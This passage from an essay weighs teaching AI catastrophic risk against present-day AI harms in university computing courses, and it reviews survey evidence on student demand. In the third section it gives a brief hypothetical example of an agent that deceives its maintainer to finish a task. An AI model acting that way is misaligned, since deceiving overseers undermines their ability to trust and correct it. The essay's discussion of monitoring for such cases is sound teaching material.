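Those who put catastrophic risk first reply that its scale outweighs everything else. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. This is a powerful reason for society to work on the problem, but a teacher planning a course has to judge how much an extra class hour for 100 undergraduates would reduce the risk, and these figures don't show that.

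Marx's suspicion about motives does not settle the matter either, because a warning that helps a company's sales could still be true. According to Constantin, Christiano has said that AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now", which is hard to explain as advertising for their products. Wennerberg also doubts Marx's explanation and presumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

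Much of the conflict over class time disappears when both sides need the same lesson. For example, a hiring model that learns to prefer people like past employees and an agent that deceives a maintainer to finish its task both follow a flawed measure of success. A class can study the two cases together, then ask what kind of monitoring would have caught each one. Researchers on the two problems seldom write papers together, so a lecturer may have to search two separate literatures to prepare the class.

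Present-day harms such as government surveillance and data centres' electricity use still need to be taught separately from misaligned agents and the control of systems that know more than their overseers, because studying one set of problems does not teach students about the other. In a short introductory module, the shared lesson and one present-day case are probably the best use of the hour, because students can test what they learn. A full course also has room for loss of control and would be incomplete without it.

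### What students ask for

The evidence on what students want is mixed. Georgia Tech's announcement of "high demand" for ethics is based on surveys of educators, while Weichert and colleagues asked students directly in autumn 2024.

| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | Nearly 70% |
| I worry about the ethical impact of future AI | Over 75% |
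| I can explain how AI can make biased or harmful decisions | Nearly 90% |
| My computing education pays sufficient attention to AI ethics | Over 60% |
| I am interested in AI policy as a career | 32% |

Most students were worried about AI and satisfied with how much ethics they were being taught. The researchers recruited them through courses on AI, machine learning or computing ethics, so they had probably heard more about the subject than other computing students. The result does little to support the claim that students are demanding more ethics teaching. The students also reported being confident that they could explain bias, but nobody checked their explanations.

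Other students, at the Singapore workshop, recommended more explicit teaching on AI ethics, the law and the social side of technology. But they had chosen to spend a day discussing how to reform their degrees, and much of their concern was standing out to employers. The competition for places in Harvard's safety course is better evidence of interest than agreement with a statement, because applicants had to complete Homework Zero. However, it shows demand only for one well-known professor's elective at a university with unusually ambitious students.

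Student demand is also an incomplete guide to what students need. Departments don't ask first-years whether they want to study discrete mathematics, and people who don't notice a problem are unlikely to ask for a course on it. Brett, another student interviewed, knew that AI raised ethical issues but found them hard to see while using it, and said they did not really affect how he used it.

The survey is also two years old, and students who have since read about Christiano's forecast or struggled to find a first job may answer differently. A department could easily repeat it with its own students and also ask which hour of their current teaching they would give up for an hour on ethics, policy or safety. Their answers would show how much they want this teaching if it had to replace something else, and which part of it they want most.
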